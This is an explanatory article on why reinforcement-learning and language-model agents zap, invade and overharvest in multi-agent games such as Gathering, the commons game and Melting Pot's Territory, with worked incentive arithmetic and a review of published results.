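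Long's explanation is that the penalty is more than twice the bonus, but this doesn't follow from the rules. Suppose an agent earns f points from its land each turn. Invading changes its score from f to f + 10 beside a peaceful neighbour, and from f − 25 to f + 10 − 25 beside a neighbour that invades. The gain is 10 in both cases, because invading a neighbour doesn't stop it from invading back. The penalty creates the dilemma by making mutual invasion worse than mutual peace, but it doesn't give either agent a reason to invade. On this arithmetic, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with greed and fear both equal to 10. Captured land complicates this a little, since a stolen square earns its new owner a point each turn and an agent blocks the square it stands on. Gathering still differs sharply, because a zapped rival can't fire until it returns.

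The Stag Hunt may come from the voting instead. If a strict majority votes to defer to the sovereign, all agents stay where they are and farm for a round, and each receives 10 points. If the vote fails, those who voted to defer lose 10 points and the others lose nothing. With two players, a strict majority means both of them, so the vote alone gives R = 10, T = 0, S = −10 and P = 0. This is a Stag Hunt with fear of 10 and greed of −10. Long mentions deferral bonuses among the rewards that affect his matrix, so much of the fear he measured may come from the 10 points a player loses by voting to defer when the other doesn't.

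Long writes in his conclusion that he has shown that a larger bonus relative to the penalty turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, but every run he reports uses the same settings, 10 and 25, and he lists varying the rewards as future work. The differences between his 15 runs come from random exploration. If the arithmetic above is roughly right, varying the bonus and penalty independently would do little to separate greed from fear, because changing the penalty would barely affect either motive and changing the bonus would move both together.

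## What changes when the resource can be exhausted or fenced off?

In Gathering, eaten apples always grow back, so agents can fight over the food supply but can't destroy it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the commons game, a larger world in which eating too many apples can end the supply for good. The game is named after the "tragedy of the commons", in which users ruin a shared pasture or fishery because each one keeps the gain from taking more but shares the loss with everyone else.

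In this environment, unlike in Gathering, attacks can reduce the number of harvesters enough for the apples to recover. They can also keep others away from a patch, which gives the attacker a reason to look after it.

### The rules of the commons game

Twelve agents move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they eat. At every step, an empty apple spot has some chance of growing a new apple, which depends on how many apples are hanging within two squares of it:

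- no apples nearby: 0
- one or two: 0.01
- three or four: 0.05
- more than four: 0.1

A spot in a dense patch refills after about 10 steps on average, and a spot with a single neighbour after about 100. Once agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows back until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the world resets.

One hit from the beam takes an agent out of the game for 25 steps but, as in Gathering, doesn't directly change anyone's score. The beam is five squares wide, and Perolat and colleagues give its length as 10 squares in one place and 20 in another. Each agent learns separately with a deep Q-network, as in Gathering, and is rewarded for the apples it collects itself.

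A small example, with illustrative numbers calculated from the regrowth rule, shows how the rule creates a dilemma. Five apple spots form a cross, so each spot is within two squares of all the others, and there are no other apples nearby.

| Apples left hanging | Chance per empty spot | Empty spots | New apples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |
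| 3 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

An agent that has the cross to itself should leave three apples hanging and eat each new one as it appears. That yields about 100 apples in an episode, while stripping the cross yields five. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the future supply is worth about 10 apples now (0.1 ÷ 0.01), compared with three for eating the remaining apples immediately.

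If several agents share the cross and all of them can be trusted to leave three apples, each agent's share of the future supply is worth 10 divided by the number of agents. With three agents this is 3.3, so restraint is still slightly better than taking the last three apples. With four it is 2.5, so taking them is better. If the others can't be trusted, taking them becomes better with fewer agents, because somebody else will get the apples an agent leaves. Keeping the others out makes restraint the better choice again.

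Perolat and colleagues confirmed the first half of this argument by training one agent alone on a small map, where it came close to the best possible harvesting policy. Such an agent can learn to conserve apples when no other agent can eat them.

### Four measures of a group

With twelve agents learning at once, one agent's score says little about how the group is doing. Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures, each averaged over episodes of T steps with N agents:

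- efficiency = apples eaten by all agents ÷ T
- equality = 1 − the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores
- sustainability = the average step at which agents eat their apples
- peace = (N × T − steps that agents spent out of the game, summed over agents) ÷ T

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every agent has the same score, towards 1, when one agent has everything. If four of the twelve agents split all the apples evenly and the other eight got none, equality would be 0.33. If agents eat steadily, sustainability is about 500 when the apples last the full 1,000-step episode and about 250 when they run out at step 500.

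The peace measure is the average number of agents in play. With 12 agents and 1,000 steps, 160 hits that each remove an agent for 25 steps take away 4,000 of the 12,000 agent-steps, and peace falls from 12 to 8. A group whose members fired constantly and always missed would have a perfect score. The beam-use rate from Gathering has the opposite bias because it counts misses as well as hits. Neither measure shows who shot first.

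### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

Training on a large open map went through three phases. The first, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, lasted roughly 900 episodes. The agents at first wandered at random and ate whatever they bumped into, so apples stayed plentiful and efficiency was near its peak. They gradually learned to head for dense patches. They found no use for the beam and fired it less, so peace rose.

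The second phase, tragedy, ran from about episode 900 to 1,500. The agents had become good enough at harvesting to strip the map of apples. In one recorded episode, every apple was gone after about 500 steps. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when acting at random.

The beam, as well as clumsy harvesting, may have helped keep apples plentiful early on. Twelve agents choosing at random among eight actions fire about 1.5 shots per step in total, and some hit other agents. The early agents were therefore reducing their own numbers by accident, and they stopped just as they learned to find apples. Perolat and colleagues don't discuss this, but it fits their finding that peace was lower at the start.

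In the third phase, maturity, agents discovered that when very few apples were left, zapping a rival saved those apples for the shooter. They gradually learned to zap even when more apples remained. Peacefulness fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their starting levels.

Yield recovered while peace declined because a zapped agent can't gather apples. Suppose each agent can gather 0.2 apples a step, as in the earlier Gathering example, and the map can supply 1.6 a step indefinitely. Twelve agents can gather 2.4 apples a step and will run the supply down, but eight can gather exactly 1.6. Reducing the number of active agents from twelve to eight takes the 160 hits worked out above, or about 13 per agent per episode. This doesn't require any agent to learn to conserve the supply, only that zapping brings it more apples.

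The agents' restraint seems to have depended on the violence and not only on practice. When Perolat and colleagues repeated the training with the beam disabled, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode, and their final sustainability was considerably lower than that of the agents that had the beam.

The three phases also complicate the link between scarcity and aggression. In Gathering, the experimenter sets the scarcity and the agents respond to it, whereas agents in the commons game cause scarcity themselves by overeating and later relieve it by fighting. Scarcity set off the fighting, but a comparison of whole training stages would show mature agents fighting most when apples were plentiful, largely because the fighting had relieved the scarcity.

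*Gossip Agents* (2026), which uses a version of the same game, attributes the recovery to excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. That is right about the cause, but exclusion takes two forms. On the open map, a zap removes an agent from the whole game for 25 steps, which benefits everyone still harvesting nearby. Zapping to keep others out of one patch mainly benefits the agent that holds it. A selfish agent should therefore have more incentive to guard a patch than to reduce the population, because it keeps more of the benefit. Perolat and colleagues didn't run a control in which the game removed random agents at the same rate, which would have shown how much of the recovery comes from having fewer agents.

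### One armed agent among twelve

To see whether an agent would learn to hold territory, Perolat and colleagues ran the game with only one of the twelve agents able to zap. That agent learned to control one area of the map, such as a lower corner, by using its beam to keep the others out. It moved within a smaller area than the eleven unarmed agents and collected more apples than they did. The unarmed agents generally stripped the rest of the map, while the armed agent's territory stayed productive.

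The other agents couldn't zap the armed agent, so self-defence can't explain its shots. This is the disarmed-rival half of the earlier test for defence and predation. The gain from removing competitors was enough to teach the agent to attack. That doesn't settle why agents fire when all twelve are armed, since each then also risks losing 25 steps to another's shot.

The unarmed agents could still do harm. In Gathering, a guard loses only the apples that an unarmed intruder takes. In the cross of five spots, an intruder that eats the last three apples gains three and destroys a supply worth about 10 to the holder. The case for calling the guard's shots defensive is therefore stronger here than in Gathering, although the rules still don't specify who owns the patch.

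The armed agent's small range suggests that it guarded a place rather than hunting rivals across the map. It may also have stayed in its own corner because that was the only place with apples left after the others had stripped everything else. A record of where and when it fired would help to decide between these explanations, but the published comparison covers only range and score.

### How to read a Schelling diagram

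The four payoffs R, T, S and P describe two players, so Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, for twelve. Each player chooses either a policy that zaps or one that doesn't. The horizontal axis shows how many players choose not to zap. One curve gives the average score of a zapper, another that of a non-zapper, and a third the average over all players. At any point on the axis, the first two curves show what an agent would score with each policy when the other players' choices are the same, so the higher curve marks the better choice.

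After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent did better by zapping no matter how many of the others zapped, so universal zapping is a stable outcome. It leaves the group worse off than it could be, because the twelve agents as a whole did best with five zappers and seven non-zappers.

At the left end of such a diagram everyone else zaps, so the gap between the curves is the gain from fighting back, which measures fear. At the right end nobody else zaps, so the gap is the gain from attacking peaceful neighbours, which measures greed. The zappers' curve was higher at both ends, so the commons game has both motives, like the Prisoner's Dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues mostly found in Gathering.

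In the commons game, the group does not do best when everybody is peaceful, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it does best when everybody cooperates. A group of five zappers and seven non-zappers outscored a group of twelve non-zappers, presumably because twelve undisturbed harvesters ate too much. Calling the peaceful policy "cooperation" would therefore be misleading, since a group of only peaceful agents damages the resource it depends on.

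The diagram also changed during training. After 500 episodes, each additional non-zapper lowered everyone's scores. By 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-zappers, an additional one helped the remaining zappers and hurt the other non-zappers. Perolat and colleagues report this without explaining it in detail. A likely reason is that skilled zappers can easily keep a non-zapper off their patch, so they do better with it as a neighbour than with another zapper, while the non-zappers have to share the depleted rest of the map with one more agent.

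### Walls and entrances

Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents a working beam and varied how easy it was to keep others out. They built three maps with the same number and arrangement of apples. In the first, walls enclosed four regions with a single entrance each. In the second, each region had two more entrances. The third had no inner walls. On a fourth map, they kept the single entrances but packed the apples in one region closer together, so they grew back faster.

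Scores were more unequal on the maps where exclusion was easier. Perolat and colleagues tracked the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes to see whether it stayed ahead. On the map with single entrances and equal regions, its lead eventually faded. On the map with one richer region, the other agents never caught up. With several entrances or no inner walls, the early leader had no advantage.

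The inequality results are good evidence that walls help an agent monopolize apples, but weaker evidence about attacks, because Perolat and colleagues didn't report how often agents zapped at the entrances. An agent could also get ahead on a walled map by being the first to learn where the entrance was, though it would struggle to keep eleven others out for long without using the beam.

Researchers later built similar rooms into Melting Pot. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes the enlarged suite, includes an open map, a map where one agent can defend a room of apples, and a map where defending a room takes two agents. It explains that a defended room turns a hard problem with many agents into several easy problems with one agent each. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), agents inside a walled region first learn to zap invaders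 coming down the corridor, and then have an incentive to harvest sustainably because they can count on eating the future apples themselves.

Two-agent rooms are harder because each agent also has to trust its partner not to overeat. The designers needed pairs that shared a room well, so during training they penalized agents for crossing the middle of it. Each agent learned to stay on one side, guarding one entrance and harvesting only there, which in effect turned the shared room back into two private ones.

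Agents trained on the group's average score instead of their own were among the best performers on the open map and the two-agent map. *Melting Pot 2.0* doesn't list the one-agent map among the places where this training did best, although the list is not complete. The map's absence is what one would expect if a single owner has enough reason to conserve apples without caring about anyone else. The suite grades a group by average return, so the one-agent map's score doesn't show which agents go without apples. The designers acknowledge this and add that they have never seen agents learn the fairer alternative of taking turns in the room.

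### When a territory is worth defending

Biologists explain territorial behavior in animals in a similar way. In 1964, the ornithologist Jerram Brown proposed that an animal defends a territory only when it gains more from the territory than it loses by defending it, including the time and energy it spends chasing intruders. This idea is now known as economic defendability. Two animals of the same species might then behave differently because one lives where food is easy to guard.

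A rough calculation for the commons game suggests that one agent can't guard the whole open map but can guard a small patch or one with a single entrance. A zapped agent stays away for 25 steps, so keeping out all eleven rivals takes 11 hits every 25 steps. If turning, aiming and firing takes three steps per hit, the guard needs 33 steps, more than the 25 available. (This somewhat overstates the time needed, because a beam five squares wide can hit several agents at once.) If only three rivals approach in that time, because the patch is small or has one entrance, the guard needs nine steps and has 16 left for eating.

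Brown compares the effort of defending a territory with what it yields. The wall experiments make a region easier to guard without changing the apples, while the map with a richer region changes the yield. Inequality rose when defence was easier, and the early leader's advantage lasted when one region was richer. Both results are in the direction Brown's idea would predict. *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration* (2026) extends the comparison with animals, drawing from queenless ants the lesson that hostility can protect a shared resource.

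Like the arithmetic for Gathering, Brown's idea suggests that fighting should be most common at moderate scarcity, since neither plentiful food nor a very poor patch is worth guarding. The commons game can't easily test this because the agents themselves determine how scarce the apples are. Testing it would require varying the regrowth probabilities while keeping the walls fixed.

In Brown's sense, an animal defends a territory when it gains more than it loses by keeping others out, even if the intruder poses no threat. Driving a harmless newcomer off a rich patch can therefore be territorial defence in Brown's terms, but the same attack could count as opportunistic predation.

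### Separate patches without walls

HarvestPatch, a later relative of the commons game, divides the apples into separate patches without enclosing them. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) used it with six agents on a 35 by 35 grid. An apple's chance of regrowing depends on how many apples are left in its patch. It is 0.025 per step with three or more apples, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and 0 with none. A hit from another agent's beam removes an agent for 50 steps, twice as long as in the commons game, and the agent returns at a random place. The beam reaches only three squares and takes four steps to recharge.

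These rules make restraint simpler than in the commons game. Suppose a patch has 30 spots. With three apples left, it produces about 0.68 apples a step, and with two left, about 0.14. The rule for agents is therefore to stop at three. With the same discounting as before, the future supply is worth about 68 apples, or 11 for each of six agents sharing it. An agent has no reason to take the last three apples unless it expects the others to take them, in which case it does better to take them first.

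Even in a peaceful group whose members trust one another, an agent gains by taking one apple too many. The agent earns a point at once and bears only a sixth of the resulting loss, which is about four apples while the patch recovers. Each agent therefore has a reason to overharvest a little, and if this happens often enough, it ruins the patch.

McKee and colleagues point out that agents can use the beam to shrink the group and ease the dilemma, but they were studying how well agents cope with unfamiliar maps and partners, and they don't report how often the agents zapped. An agent scored highest when it had trained on a few maps and joined five agents that had trained on many, and lowest when it had trained on many and joined five that had trained on a few. Agents with varied training seem to have left more for a newcomer, which could mean that they ate less, fought less or harvested less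 skilfully.

### Language-model agents in a harvest game

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of five language-model agents in a harvest game called OpenHarvest. An eaten apple grows back only while others hang nearby, so a patch eaten bare is dead for the rest of the 400-step trial. The instructions explain this, but the agents have little means of enforcing restraint. They don't know in advance how much each colour and ripeness of apple is worth. They play five trials on the same map and keep notes from one trial to the next.

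All eight models that Guo and colleagues tested exhausted the orchard in every trial. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents made it last longest, but from the third trial on, most of those agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile because the others would take the apples. In a mixed team with four other models, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped holding back, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did for teams of the other models.

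At least one agent tried using its beam to protect the supply. After a trial in the mixed team, the Claude agent noted that another agent was stripping most of the patches and that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." The rules partly explain why. A hit sends an agent back to a spawn point and freezes it for 12 steps, about half the removal time in the commons game. Each hit takes the guard three steps, so keeping four rivals frozen would take all its time. The rivals' walk back to the apples gives the guard some slack, but it still has almost no time to eat.

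Perolat and colleagues' agents also had thousands of episodes to learn that persistent zapping is worthwhile, while the language-model agents had five trials. Guo and colleagues' results don't show that language-model agents fail to learn to hold territory, because the agents had to give up a lot to hold territory in that environment, and the paper doesn't report how often or where they zapped.

Guo and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram using GPT-6 Luna for all five agents, telling each one to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. In OpenHarvest, the selfish agents earned more than the group-minded ones regardless of how many of the others were group-minded, so both fear and greed were present. The two options in this diagram are attitudes towards the group, whereas in Perolat and colleagues' diagram they are zapping and not zapping. A group-minded agent might zap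 a rival to save a patch, and a selfish one might never fire. Fear in Guo and colleagues' diagram therefore mostly reflects what an agent loses by leaving apples for others to take, and it would exist even if no agent had a beam.

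## How does fighting over territory start and spread in Melting Pot?

An agent in the commons game could hold a patch of apples by zapping whoever came near, but it did not own the patch under the rules. In Territory, a family of three games in the Melting Pot suite, players own walls by painting them in their own colour, and they earn reward from the walls they own. Other players can paint over those walls, shoot holes in them or shoot the owner. A player that loses a shootout is out for the rest of the game.

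Melting Pot is a collection of multi-agent games for testing whether agents can cope with others they haven't met before. Google DeepMind's public code repository, *Melting Pot*, describes more than 50 games and over 256 tests. The designers call each physical world, together with its rules, a substrate. Researchers can train their own agents, called focal agents, on a substrate for as long as they like. The tests then place the focal agents among unfamiliar background bots that the designers trained in advance. In Territory, the bots range from very aggressive to completely inactive, but the reasons to fight come from the substrate itself.

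### Paint and zaps

Every wall starts grey. A player claims one by touching it with a paintbrush or by flinging paint forward, which reaches two squares. The paint is wet at first and earns nothing. If nobody repaints the wall for 25 steps, it dries, and from then on the wall has a 0.01 chance at each step of giving its owner one point. A dry wall therefore earns about one point every hundred steps, wherever its owner is.

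Unlike apples in Gathering, dry walls give reward without further work, so a player can benefit from any number of them. Twenty extra walls are worth as much to a player that already has a hundred as to a player that has none.

Each player also has a zapping beam. Two hits destroy a wall, leaving floor that anyone can walk across and nobody can paint. Two hits also remove a player permanently, unlike in Gathering or the commons game. The removed player's walls immediately turn grey again, and to claim them, the attacker has to paint them before someone else does.

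These rules come from *Melting Pot 2.0*. *Territory*, the documentation for a version of the game built on the PettingZoo programming library, gives the same rules, including permanent removal, and adds that the first hit freezes a player. In that version, whoever hits first should have a large advantage, since the victim can't fire back while the attacker lines up a second shot.

A successful attack in Territory removes the rival for the rest of the game, whereas a Gathering agent has to attack again every time its rival returns. The victim in Territory can't take revenge, so the attacker's only risks are losing the fight or being attacked by another agent.

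An agent that sees an attack could still treat the attacker differently afterwards. Unlike the agents in Gathering, those trained in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, which introduced the suite, had recurrent networks that can carry information forward from earlier observations. But a Melting Pot agent normally sees only nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side, so it will miss most fights between other players.

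Players can also fight with paint alone, by painting over a rival's wall to take it. If two players keep repainting the same wall at intervals of less than 25 steps, the paint never dries and neither player earns anything from the wall.

The designers describe one such move, flinging paint at a wall two squares thick that separates two players. Each player might expect to own the side that faces it, but the paint covers both squares in one shot. The designers write that the player on the far side "might reasonably perceive that as a somewhat aggressive action", though less aggressive than zapping. That player can't tell from the paint whether the other is trying to move the border or just painting two squares at once. The paintbrush is less ambiguous because it colours only the wall it touches. However, a learning agent will tend to fling paint because it earns twice as much per shot, whether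 or not it would ever go on to invade.

### The three maps

The maps differ mainly in how much they help players agree on borders. The sizes below are based on images from the PettingZoo version, where each square is eight pixels wide.

| Map | Players | Size in squares | Starting positions | Walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 9 | 39 × 23 | Close together, some distance from any wall | Denser in some areas than others |
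| Rooms | 9 | 21 × 21, with edges that wrap around | Separate rooms | Enclose each player's room |
| Inside Out | 5 | 23 × 23 | Around the outside of a maze | A new random maze every episode |

In Rooms, the obvious division is for each player to paint the walls of the room it starts in, which the designers call an easy policy to carry out. If the nine rooms form a three-by-three block, as the dimensions suggest, the wrapped edges give every player four neighbours, so no player has the safety of a corner.

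In Inside Out, players paint their way inwards and soon run into each other. The maze is different every time, so they can't memorize a border during training. The designers say that high scores depend on players quickly reaching tacit agreements about the borders between their territories.

Open gives players the fewest cues for dividing up the walls, since they start in a crowd with no claims. The crowd also weakens the case for shooting first. Suppose all nine players would otherwise end up with equal shares of the walls. Removing one raises everyone else's share from a ninth to an eighth, so the attacker bears all of the risk and gets an eighth of the benefit. If losing the fight means earning nothing, attacking is worthwhile only for a player with more than an 8/9 chance of winning.

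### What a first strike is worth

The incentives are different once players have settled next to each other. In a made-up example, two neighbours each hold 20 dry walls with 500 steps left, so each expects 20 × 0.01 × 500 = 100 points if neither attacks. Whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.7, and the loser earns nothing more. The winner immediately repaints the loser's 20 walls, which dry after 25 steps and yield 20 × 0.01 × 475 = 95 points.

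Striking first is then worth 0.7 × (100 + 95) = 136.5, compared with 100 for peace. Attacking would be the better choice even if the neighbour were harmless, so the motive is greed.

If the captured walls yield nothing, perhaps because the fight destroyed them or other players painted them first, striking first is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. Waiting is worth 100 if the neighbour does not strike, but only 30 if it does, because the waiting player then survives with probability 0.3. If the neighbour strikes with probability q, waiting is worth 100 − 70q. Fear of being attacked is then the only reason to attack, and striking first is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%.

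The same example gives the four payoffs from the matrix games. P is the payoff when both players strike at once, assuming each is equally likely to win.

| Yield of captured walls | R | T | S | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 100 | 136.5 | 58.5 | 97.5 | 36.5 | 39 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 47.5 | 100 | 103.25 | 44.25 | 73.75 | 3.25 | 29.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
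| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 50 | −30 | 20 | Stag Hunt |

The threshold is higher in the bottom row of the matrix, because a player that can't shoot before its neighbour has only even odds. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60%, compared with 43% for a player that can shoot first.

The middle row is relevant to Rooms because a removed player's walls turn grey and its other neighbours can paint them too. If the attacker gets only half of them, its gain from attacking a peaceful neighbour almost disappears, while the fear motive remains large. An attacker also gains less if it destroys walls on its way in. With these numbers, greed disappears if 11 of the 20 captured walls are gone.

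Whether greed justifies an attack also depends heavily on the advantage of striking first. With 95 points to capture, the attacker needs to win with probability above 0.513, so at even odds it would do slightly better to stay at home. This is Jervis's point about whether attack has the advantage over defence. The drying time matters much less, because even if paint took 100 steps to dry, the captured walls would yield 80 points and striking first would be worth 126. Drying paint does protect the neighbours near the end of the game. If paint takes 25 steps to dry, striking first against a peaceful neighbour is no longer worthwhile when fewer than about 44 steps remain.

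Players with little land have the most to gain. Ignoring the drying time, an attacker with w walls gains by striking a neighbour with v walls if

p(w + v) > w

where p is the chance of winning. At p = 0.7, attacking pays if the neighbour has at least 43% as many walls as the attacker. A player with 10 walls beside one with 20 roughly doubles its expected income by attacking, from 50 to 101.5. A player with no walls has nothing to lose.

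This suggests that scarcity would encourage fighting in Territory. While there are grey walls within reach, a player can paint 20 of them without risk and expect almost 195 points in all, which is more than it expects from attacking. Once players have claimed every wall, a player can only get more by taking them from others. Maps with more walls per player should therefore have fewer fights. Comparing the three maps can't test this, because they also differ in layout and starting positions, and two of them have the same number of players.

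### How one invasion spreads

In the designers' account of Rooms, war begins when one player gets "too greedy" and shoots through a wall to invade a neighbour's room, which gives it a chance of a large reward. This leaves its own room undefended, so it becomes rational for another neighbour to invade that room. The second invader also leaves a room empty, and the invasions spread around the map. Any walls the invaders destroy are lost to everyone for the rest of the game.

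The arithmetic above supports part of this account. Suppose the first invader wins and now holds 40 walls. A third player with 20 walls and a wet-paint delay of 25 steps could then capture walls worth 190 points instead of 95. It would need only a 35% chance of winning to gain by attacking, compared with 51% when everyone had 20 walls. Its chances have probably improved as well, because the winner has twice as much wall to watch and can see only a small part of the map.

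This risk should discourage the first invasion if players can foresee it. If the winner has more than about a 27% chance of losing everything to a third player, and would have been safe at home, its expected score falls from 136.5 points to below 100. Learning agents don't work this out in advance, so they would have to experience enough collapses in training to lower the value they place on invading. An invader that another player removes hundreds of steps later may not connect its removal to the invasion.

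In the designers' account, the first player invades for gain and each of the others takes advantage of an empty room. The whole war is opportunistic predation, and nobody attacks out of fear. It would be a spiral in Van Evera's sense but not in Jervis's, because no player misjudges another's hostility.

Fear could produce the same sequence of attacks, though. Suppose Red leaves its room to attack Blue, and Green lives on Red's other side. Green now has an empty room next door, but it has also learned that Red attacks its neighbours, and it may be next if Red returns with twice the land. Both reasons to invade arise at once, so a recording of Green's invasion wouldn't show which one mattered. Green attacking Red itself, rather than painting the empty room, would be slightly better evidence of fear, although removing Red also frees Red's walls.

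War can also start without an aggressor. The designers point out that a player that takes over an inactive neighbour's room may end up with more territory than it can defend, which could tempt others to invade.

*Territory* describes over-expansion and destructive zap wars as bad outcomes for a group, along with truces in which everyone paints a small, safe corner and leaves the most valuable contested walls unpainted. A group in such a truce would fire few shots and look peaceful by any measure of beam use, but its players would be losing income because each avoids places where another might attack.

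### What trained agents earned

The published training results include rewards but not counts of attacks. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* covers three learning algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, each trained for a billion steps. In one version each agent learned from its own reward, and in the other it learned from the group's average reward. The table shows the average reward per player when the agents played with their training group.

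| Algorithm | Open, own reward | Open, group reward | Rooms, own reward | Rooms, group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 77.3 | 19.7 | 236.3 | 199.4 |
| OPRE | 60.6 | 58.5 | 220.3 | 112.2 |
| V-MPO | 62.6 | 23.0 | 54.4 | 233.3 |

Agents that acted at random earned 4.8 in Open and 10.4 in Rooms.

The V-MPO scores in Rooms look most like the result of fighting. Agents that learned from their own reward earned less than a quarter as much as agents that shared reward. Sharing reward removes most of the reason to take a neighbour's walls, since the group gains nothing when a wall changes hands. In Open, the selfish V-MPO agents did about as well as the OPRE agents, so they had learned to paint. Still, the low scores in Rooms could also come from agents leaving most of their walls grey.

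In Rooms, A3C and OPRE agents earned four times as much as selfish V-MPO agents with the same incentives. If fighting explains the V-MPO score, then whether a group fights depends on the learning algorithm as well as the rules of Territory. That would fit a game with several stable outcomes, such as a Stag Hunt.

A high average reward doesn't prove that the players were peaceful, however. In the two-player example, a conquest that leaves every wall standing lowers the average income per player only from 100 to 97.5, because the winner earns nearly everything the loser would have earned. Average reward therefore drops when walls go to waste, but hardly changes when a player is removed. The A3C agents in Rooms may have kept to their own rooms, or a few of them may have taken over several rooms early and with little damage. Recording how many players survived, or how equally they earned, would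 distinguish between these cases.

In Open, sharing reward never helped, and it made two of the three algorithms much worse. One would expect it to help if fighting were the main problem. The designers say shared reward can fail because an agent that receives the group's average has trouble working out which of its own actions helped, and it may learn to do little and live off the others' work. In Open, an agent that learned this would stop painting as well as zapping.

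In *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a collection of workshop papers, Vargas and colleagues tested whether agents learn better with a second neural network that monitors the first. In Inside Out, the second network bets on whether the latest reward beats the recent average. After 1.5 million training steps, agents earned 76.5 with the second network and 63.5 without it. For comparison, agents in *Melting Pot 2.0* earned 80.3, with a spread of ±48, after a billion steps.

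Agents with a tiny fraction of the training earned nearly as much as the fully trained ones. Most of the income in Inside Out may come from painting, which agents learn quickly, while later practice in attacking and defending may mostly move walls from one player to another. The wide spread around the fully trained score could be because some groups settled on borders and others wrecked the maze. Groups could also have differed for reasons unrelated to fighting, such as how quickly they explored an unfamiliar maze. Vargas and colleagues compare only rewards, so their comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

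Rooms was also one of four substrates in the competition that Trivedi, Khan and colleagues describe in *Melting Pot Contest*. The organizers tested entrants' agents in scenarios the agents hadn't trained on.

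## What do Melting Pot's test opponents reveal about why an agent attacks?

A Melting Pot test keeps the training map and rules and changes only some of the players. If an agent attacks one kind of neighbour and leaves another alone, the difference has to come from the neighbours. In Territory, the painting game, the neighbours include bots that invade, bots that do nothing and bots that mostly keep to their own walls. The tests therefore seem well suited to separating defence from predation, but they haven't done so far, mainly because the published results are average rewards, not records of who zapped whom.

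### How a test works

Each test, called a scenario, fixes the number of focal agents and background bots. The focal agents don't learn during a scenario, but they can still react to what they see. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority. In Rooms, for example, eight of them share the map with one bot. In visitor mode they are the minority, and one focal agent joins eight bots. The score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the focal agents only.

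The designers rescale this average so that 0 is the worst result and 1 the best. The worst usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the best from an "exploiter", an agent trained on the test scenario itself, including its bots. The focal agents never trained against these bots.

### The opponents in Territory

The designers trained the aggressive bots on the ordinary reward for owning walls, but alongside other agents that received extra reward for zapping. According to *Melting Pot 2.0*, the designers wanted bots that fight hard while still pursuing territory, and the resulting bots frequently invade their neighbours and claim their walls.

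These bots were not rewarded for attacking, so they learned to attack from training alongside agents that did so compulsively. They may have learned it as self-defence, since an agent surrounded by compulsive zappers does well to zap first. But the zappers also kept removing players, which turned walls grey and made invasion more rewarding, so the bots may have learned to attack for gain. In either case, they went on to invade neighbours that were not compulsive zappers, so even a habit that began as self-defence would look like predation in the test.

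The table lists the main opponents and the designers' advice on how to treat them. The painter comes from the 2021 version of the suite, and the idle bot and the tolerant neighbour come from the later version.

| Opponent | Does it attack? | Does it own walls? | The designers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressor | Often | Yes | Defend yourself, or flee if there is free land |
| Idle bot | Never | No | Take a share of the land it leaves unclaimed, or all of it if every neighbour is idle |
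| Tolerant neighbour | Rarely, and sometimes when attacked | Yes, a moderate number | Tolerate a single one; a lone visitor among several should claim a large territory |
| Painter | Rarely | Yes, and it paints over other players' walls | Often, zap it early |

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* describes a painter bot that runs around the Open map claiming as much as it can and seldom fires. The paper recommends removing this bot early so that the other players can divide the walls according to their own convention. By this standard, a good agent sometimes shoots first at a player that is unlikely to shoot at all. Whether that counts as defence depends on whether losing a wall to paint counts as harm. The same problem came up with the apple guard in Gathering.

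### Zapping a bot that does nothing

An agent that zaps an idle bot can't be retaliating, because the bot has done nothing to it. The attack doesn't fit predation either, because a predator attacks for gain and an idle bot has nothing to take. The bot owns no walls and will never claim any, so the agent could paint the walls around it just as easily without zapping it, and the attack wastes at least a few steps.

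An idle bot therefore poses no threat, and zapping it brings no gain, so an agent that knew the bot would stay idle would have neither reason to fire. If it fires anyway, it must be acting on an expectation that is false in this scenario, or firing by accident. It might fire in defence because it expects the bot to attack, or fire to keep the land for itself because it expects the bot to start painting. The designers seem to have the second possibility in mind when they write that a lone visitor in Open could rationally claim all the walls after zapping its "potential competitors" at the start.

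An agent could learn that a bot is idle by watching it stand still. Suppose an ordinary player stands still on half of all steps, and the agent initially believes that one neighbour in a hundred is idle. Each step that a neighbour stays still doubles the odds that it is idle. After seven such steps the neighbour is slightly more likely to be idle than not, and after 14 the chance is above 99%. A shot in the first few steps could therefore be reasonable caution, but caution hardly justifies a shot after the agent has watched the bot stand still for a long time.

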